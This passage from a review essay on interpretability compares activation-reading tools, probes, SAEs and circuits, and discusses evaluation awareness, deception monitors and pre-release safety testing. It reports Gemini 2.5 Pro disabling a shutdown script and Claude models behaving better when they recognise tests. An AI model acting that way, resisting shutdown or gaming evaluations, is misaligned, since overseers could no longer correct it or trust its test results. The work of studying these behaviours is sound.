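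4. Have another language model judge whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when max is 10 and min is 2. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one answer, so the original names had apparently caused it.

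The test is based on the agent's experiments rather than its explanation. Each claim in the test is that a certain edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and results in between are left out. Renaming the parameters changed the frequency by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the agent thought worth trying.

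Three filters removed claims with vague causes, edits whose effects didn't recur, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma. A second language model, the predictor, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the other conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times. The table gives the AUROC of its estimates:

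| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for claims that had not passed the filters. Varying the number of consultations and the number of tokens examined made little difference. All four authors had worked on activation oracles and three on natural language autoencoders, so unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain the results.

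### Why reading activations did not help

Each claim relates a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The parts of the autoencoder's output that the predictor consulted contained an explicit statement of the cause for only three of 479 true claims.

Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. They therefore carried some information, but nearly all of it was already visible in the conversation. Adding their frequency to the predictor's estimates raised the AUROC by 0.001.

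The tools did affect the predictions. With the autoencoder, Opus 4.8 more often concluded that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

In one failure, relevant descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals and filled in "xqc", though the user had not named a streamer. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of another tool, and replacing it there stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, which xQc is. The predictor therefore concluded that changing the default would have no effect, although it had leaned towards the correct answer when given only the conversation.

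Planted behaviours are easier to find with the same tools because the concept that reveals them is missing from the conversation. In this task, the cause was already in the prompt, and the difficulty was telling which of several visible features had an effect. Peng, Movva and colleagues' distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't quite cover this task, because the claim names both the feature and the behaviour but the relation between them is unknown.

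Training on the outcomes of such experiments worked better. After training on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted new ones about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen's behaviour equally well from the same data, so Qwen does not seem to have used any special access to its own internals.

### Guessing the cause from the behaviour

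Developers of these tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses, which the main test doesn't measure. Karvonen and colleagues therefore went back to four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural language autoencoder to explain a behaviour. They wrote a description of each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses, ten times each. The table shows how often the published cause came first, and how often it was among the first three:

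| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in Russian to English prompts | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring a tool's wrong result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Completing a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

In the last case, the model had memorised the problem with an incorrect answer during training. Both Claude models' training data end before the autoencoder paper appeared, so neither model can have read these explanations there. But they may have read that language models plan their rhymes, because Lindsey and others published that finding about another model in 2025. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes and could have unintentionally hinted at them.

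This small test comes closer than the benchmarks to comparing starting points, because one side begins with guesses about the behaviour and the other with the activations. It suggests that guessing would have put the right explanation on the list in all four cases. The guesser would still have had to find out which guess was right, and the autoencoder may have helped with that. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could usually find an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, but have not measured this. They agree that tools can help suggest hypotheses in other work, such as scanning large numbers of conversations or investigating a model with a planted quirk.

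They name several limits of the main test. Anyone who can run the model could make the edit and observe the result, so the test is a proxy for cases where that is impossible, such as deciding whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised an evaluation. The predictors could read activations but not change them through steering or activation patching, since an intervention would come close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the edits. The experiment also can't show whether the causal relation is absent from the activations, which all three tools read, or present in a form that these tools fail to bring out. If it is absent, finding it would require the weights or a circuit.

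## Choosing a starting point and combining the two

In response to disappointing results like these, some researchers want to stop taking networks apart and study them at a higher level instead, while others want to take them apart more thoroughly. Existing evidence can partly test both sides' premises.

### Arguments for starting from the top

Zou and colleagues borrow the physicist P. W. Anderson's argument that nobody can explain complex phenomena from their parts alone. They add that finding circuits takes a lot of manual work. Some networks also keep working after a whole layer is removed, which they consider incompatible with an explanation purely in terms of circuits. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar case, noting that meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule. Its writer speaks as one of the researchers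 behind representation engineering, the approach it recommends.

The weather analogy supports using large units of analysis, but it doesn't show that researchers should start by naming a concept. PCA of a layer, for example, uses a large unit without starting from a concept. Small-scale theories also remain useful after researchers find a large-scale rule. As Olah points out in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), the ideal gas law fails when a gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting such exceptions requires a smaller-scale theory.

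The argument from removing layers is weaker than it looks. Suppose ten layers each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer scores 5. Removing any one layer leaves the right answer ahead by 9 to 5, even though every layer contributed and a circuit diagram could show how. Circuit researchers found a real example of this kind of robustness in GPT-2's backup name movers. Redundancy does make circuit work harder, because the effect of removing a part can be smaller than the part's normal contribution.

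AI Frontiers also argues that because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, an explanation short enough to read must leave out rare cases, where the risks often lie. This objection is serious, but it applies to concept directions at least as much as to circuits. At two bytes per number, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, while a direction in a layer with 8,192 dimensions takes up 16 kilobytes. The truth probes that failed on sycophantic lies are an example of what such a small summary can miss.

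AI Frontiers describes the returns from a decade of mechanistic work as "roughly nonexistent". One of its examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. But the list of failures also includes saliency maps, which don't break the network into parts. It includes no failures of representation engineering, although that method's reading vectors steered less well than SAE latents in AxBench.

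### Arguments for starting without a theory

Olah, by contrast, warns that a top-down search can easily find support for a mistaken hypothesis, because a network performs so much computation that some of it will correlate with almost any plausible hypothesis. His example is an image network that recognises dogs' heads. In the layer before the head detector, separate parts detect snouts, fur and eyes. If each outputs 1 when it finds its target, a probe that adds the outputs and requires a total of 3 will seem to find a dog-head detector in that layer, although the network doesn't combine them until the next one.

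Olah proposes building on small circuits instead, because claims about their behaviour become questions of mathematics. What a given circuit computes is a mathematical question, but Méloux and colleagues found that many circuits can fit the same behaviour even in a tiny network, and mathematics alone doesn't determine which to prefer.

A second argument for starting without a theory is that networks may use concepts that humans lack. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah objects to defining a feature as a property that people can articulate, because the definition excludes features they don't understand. Nobody could label examples of such a feature to train a probe.

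Zou and colleagues also hope to extract "superhuman representations". They recommend using texts without labels, or texts written by the model itself, to avoid annotators' biases. But they still name the concept in the prompt. The method might therefore reveal that a model judges honesty better than people do, but not that it has a concept for which people have no word. An unlabelled search could return a direction for such a concept. People would still have to understand it, as when researchers used examples to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

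In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety requires an account of how the whole system is organised, since explanations of single decisions don't predict what it will do in new situations. They describe CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on the apple, which ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. Researchers explained the error by examining the network and finding neurons that respond to both pictures and text. This is good evidence for looking inside a network without a specific hypothesis, though a partial account of CLIP was enough to explain the error. Kästner and Crook concede that the research they recommend may need significantly more time and labour.

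### Using each level to correct the other

Vilas and colleagues want findings about a network's parts and theories about its task to constrain each other. They cite brain research, where scientists had long known which circuits take part in speech but understood their functions better only after proposing the steps needed to process speech. In a language model, researchers located facts in the middle MLP layers, but changing those layers didn't edit the facts as expected. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers might have described the layers' role more accurately if they had first written out the steps of factual recall.

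Low-level details also constrain high-level theories. If a theory attributes to a transformer an algorithm that no transformer can carry out, the theory has to change. In the Othello work, researchers restated the concept they were probing for because of a single neuron.

This only helps if the two kinds of evidence are reasonably independent. If someone describes a latent from 50 texts and then trains a probe on the same 50 texts, the latent and the probe will probably agree even when both respond to a confound.

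### What should count as progress

In late 2025 the debate turned to how researchers can tell whether their methods work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda (2025) presented the same change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now measures progress by proxy tasks, which are tests on current models, such as auditing games, that stand in for a longer-term goal.

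The team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. It judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, so the team learned little from reducing it. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on SAE latents would generalise better to new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. The team concluded that SAEs are useful for discovering the unexpected, but that someone looking for something specific should build a dataset for it.

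Proxy tasks can mislead as well. A detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of them but miss a model that deceives strategically.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding networks. He compares current methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He also argues that a method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on a very different future model.

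Gao proposes two measures of progress. For features, researchers would predict a feature's activations from its description, replace the real values with the predictions and check whether the model still performs well. For circuits, they would use causal scrubbing or something stricter. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

As evidence of progress, Gao says his team can explain behaviours about as complex as indirect object identification with around half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The GPT-2 circuit used 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. However, Gao's team trained new models to be sparse, which is easier than explaining an existing model. One reader of the essay objected more fundamentally that being sure of any answer about a network requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would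 invalidate it, which involves more detail than any human can hold in mind.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both essays, proposes training an AI assistant on tasks that should require knowledge of a network's internals. In its example, an encoder compresses activations into a short list of active concepts, which people can also read. A decoder then answers questions about the model's behaviour using only this list. The measure of progress is the assistant's performance.

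This assumes that an assistant can't do well without learning how the network works. Karvonen and colleagues' results cast doubt on this for one task, since Llama learned to predict Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, without access to Qwen's activations. The decoder never sees the prompt, so it can't take quite the same shortcut, but the list of concepts could just summarise the prompt. A better test would be to predict the results of changes to internal values, another task the essay suggests.

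The right measure depends partly on what the method is for. A task score is enough for a detector that will be used in conditions like those in the test. It is weaker support for a claim about future models. Gao's measures would be more useful for such a claim if any method could do well on them.

It also matters when researchers choose a task. Google DeepMind describes a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers explored for a month or two before they noticed that the first principal component seemed to represent the assistant character, and only then turned the finding into measurable tasks, such as making a model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind suspects that a task chosen at the start might have produced nothing useful, but it still advises researchers to set a time limit before they start exploring. Its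 own team aims for about two weeks, but says the right length varies between projects.

### Questions that decide the choice

If a researcher can define a concept and label examples of it, it is usually best to start with the concept. In the head-to-head comparisons, directions trained on labelled texts were generally the best at detection. To check that the definition is clear enough, a researcher can give it to two people and see whether they label the same texts the same way. If they disagree, a probe trained on their labels will learn a mixture of their interpretations, and it may be better to search the network first and define the concept later.

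The choice also depends on whether the aim is to monitor a known risk or find an unknown one. Monitoring needs a detector with very few false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it will flag 95 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms will be correct. An unlabelled search can tolerate more mistakes because someone will test each finding separately. For example, two researchers using SAEs to study invented answers came across latents that seemed to track whether the model had learned facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent answers or decline to answer simple questions, which supported the interpretation.

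People need to know the mechanism when they want to explain why a behaviour occurs or predict whether it will persist after the model changes, but they don't always have to look inside the model to find it. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. Google DeepMind read the model's written reasoning, which took very little work compared with a circuit study. The reasoning suggested that Gemini was confused because it couldn't both finish its task and allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

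Costs vary enormously between methods:

| Method | Data | Computing | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from contrasting texts | From one pair to a few hundred | One run of the model per text | Writing the texts and varying possible confounds |
| SAE | Often billions of tokens | Training the dictionary, unless a suitable one exists | Describing latents and checking the descriptions |
| Circuit | Prompts for one task | Many runs with changed internal values | About a day in Gao's sparse models, months in Chinchilla |

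A difference of means from 200 sentence pairs needs 400 activations, while Paulo and Belrose trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens. Once someone has trained an SAE, though, others can use it for many questions, so the training matters less in the comparison. Google DeepMind likewise recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders.

### One question taken through both approaches

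Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Whether a model represents this internally is a good question for combining the approaches, since the concept seems easy to state but is hard to label. Each step of a combined procedure can correct some mistakes and not others:

| Step | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
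|---|---|---|
| Search without labels | A list limited to what the researchers expected | Gaps in the dictionary or in the texts searched |
| Write down the concept | A label vague enough to fit any result | A definition that doesn't match the model's own distinctions |
| Collect fresh labelled data | A description that fits only the first examples | Confounds that nobody varied |
| Intervene | A direction that has no effect on behaviour | Side effects that look like the predicted effect |
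| Test a rival explanation | A real effect with the wrong interpretation | Explanations that nobody proposed |
| Return to the search | A concept that covers only part of the behaviour | Blind spots that every search shares |

The search could begin with latents that are unusually active while the model works through safety tests. Researchers would describe each one without first asking whether it relates to testing. Some might respond to placeholder names or implausible companies, and others to exams. Reading the model's written reasoning takes less work and may also supply candidates, but it misses any awareness that the model doesn't express.

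The written concept might be "the model represents the present conversation as a test of its own behaviour". This excludes conversations that are only about testing, and cases where the model only suspects that a user is lying.

Labelling is harder than it seems because researchers know which conversations are tests, but the concept concerns what the model takes them to be. A realistic test may fool the model, and an odd request from a real user may look like a test. Typical tests and typical conversations therefore can't distinguish a representation of being tested from a response to artificial details. The new data need to vary the details and the evidence about testing separately. The table shows how three possible directions should respond:

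| Text | Being tested | Artificial details | Testing as a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical test with placeholder names | High | High | Low |
| Typical real conversation | Low | Low | Low |
| Realistic task with convincing evidence of a test | High | Low | High |
| Realistic task with a notice that testing has ended | Low | Low | High |
| Placeholder names with the same notice | Low | High | High |

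These predictions assume that the model represents the notice as true. If it doesn't, the value along the first direction could be high in the last row, and the researchers might wrongly reject that direction.

Anthropic carried out the intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Google DeepMind. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising the tests. Subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness raised the rate to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

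The 8% figure is only as reliable as the evidence that the intervention removed evaluation awareness and did nothing else. For example, if random directions of the same length raised the rate to 5%, most of the effect would need another explanation. Google DeepMind also reports that several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Researchers should therefore choose the direction that best suppresses awareness and then measure misalignment, because choosing the direction that causes the most misalignment would favour the expected result.

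Anthropic's later work on Claude Opus 4.6 provides a rival explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppressing representations of evaluation awareness made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. The model may have behaved well because it thought it was being tested. But Anthropic also suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, in which case it would also do this with real users.

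One way to separate these explanations is to measure the representations during real attempts at misuse. If they are as active then as in the tests, the model's good behaviour should carry over to ordinary use. If they are active only in tests, the tests probably make the model look safer than it is. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's suggestion should be fairly easy to test.

He adds that steering reduced the awareness Claude expressed but had little effect on awareness it didn't express. Researchers could therefore return to the search, removing the first direction and looking for latents that still distinguish conversations the model takes for tests, much as HARP removes one theme before looking for the next. They would need to describe any second direction separately and test it with fresh data and a new intervention. Finding none would be weak evidence that the model has no further awareness,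 because the dictionary might lack the relevant latent.

### Internal methods in tests before release

In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE latents as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". This work was part of a broader alignment assessment that also covered sabotage, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (finding an unintended way to score well on a task).

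For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAEs for monitoring as well as investigation. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of an independent summary of the system card, the SAE covered a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradients to find latents that affected the model's behaviour, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Another page of the summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and checked them using latents for concepts such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness. This combines the two approaches, since the dictionary was learned without labels but the system checked for concepts that people already considered important.

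Kramár and colleagues describe Google's probes for harmful requests as monitors for models in use, not as a way of examining a model before release. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also read transcripts from reinforcement learning. The team found some evaluation awareness and unexpected remarks such as "My trust in reality is fading", without needing the model's activations.

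Evidence from inside the model is only one part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments for believing that severe misalignment hasn't gone unnoticed across a model's behaviour. They rely on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training and the training processes themselves. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to this report for its judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. The Risk Report lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.
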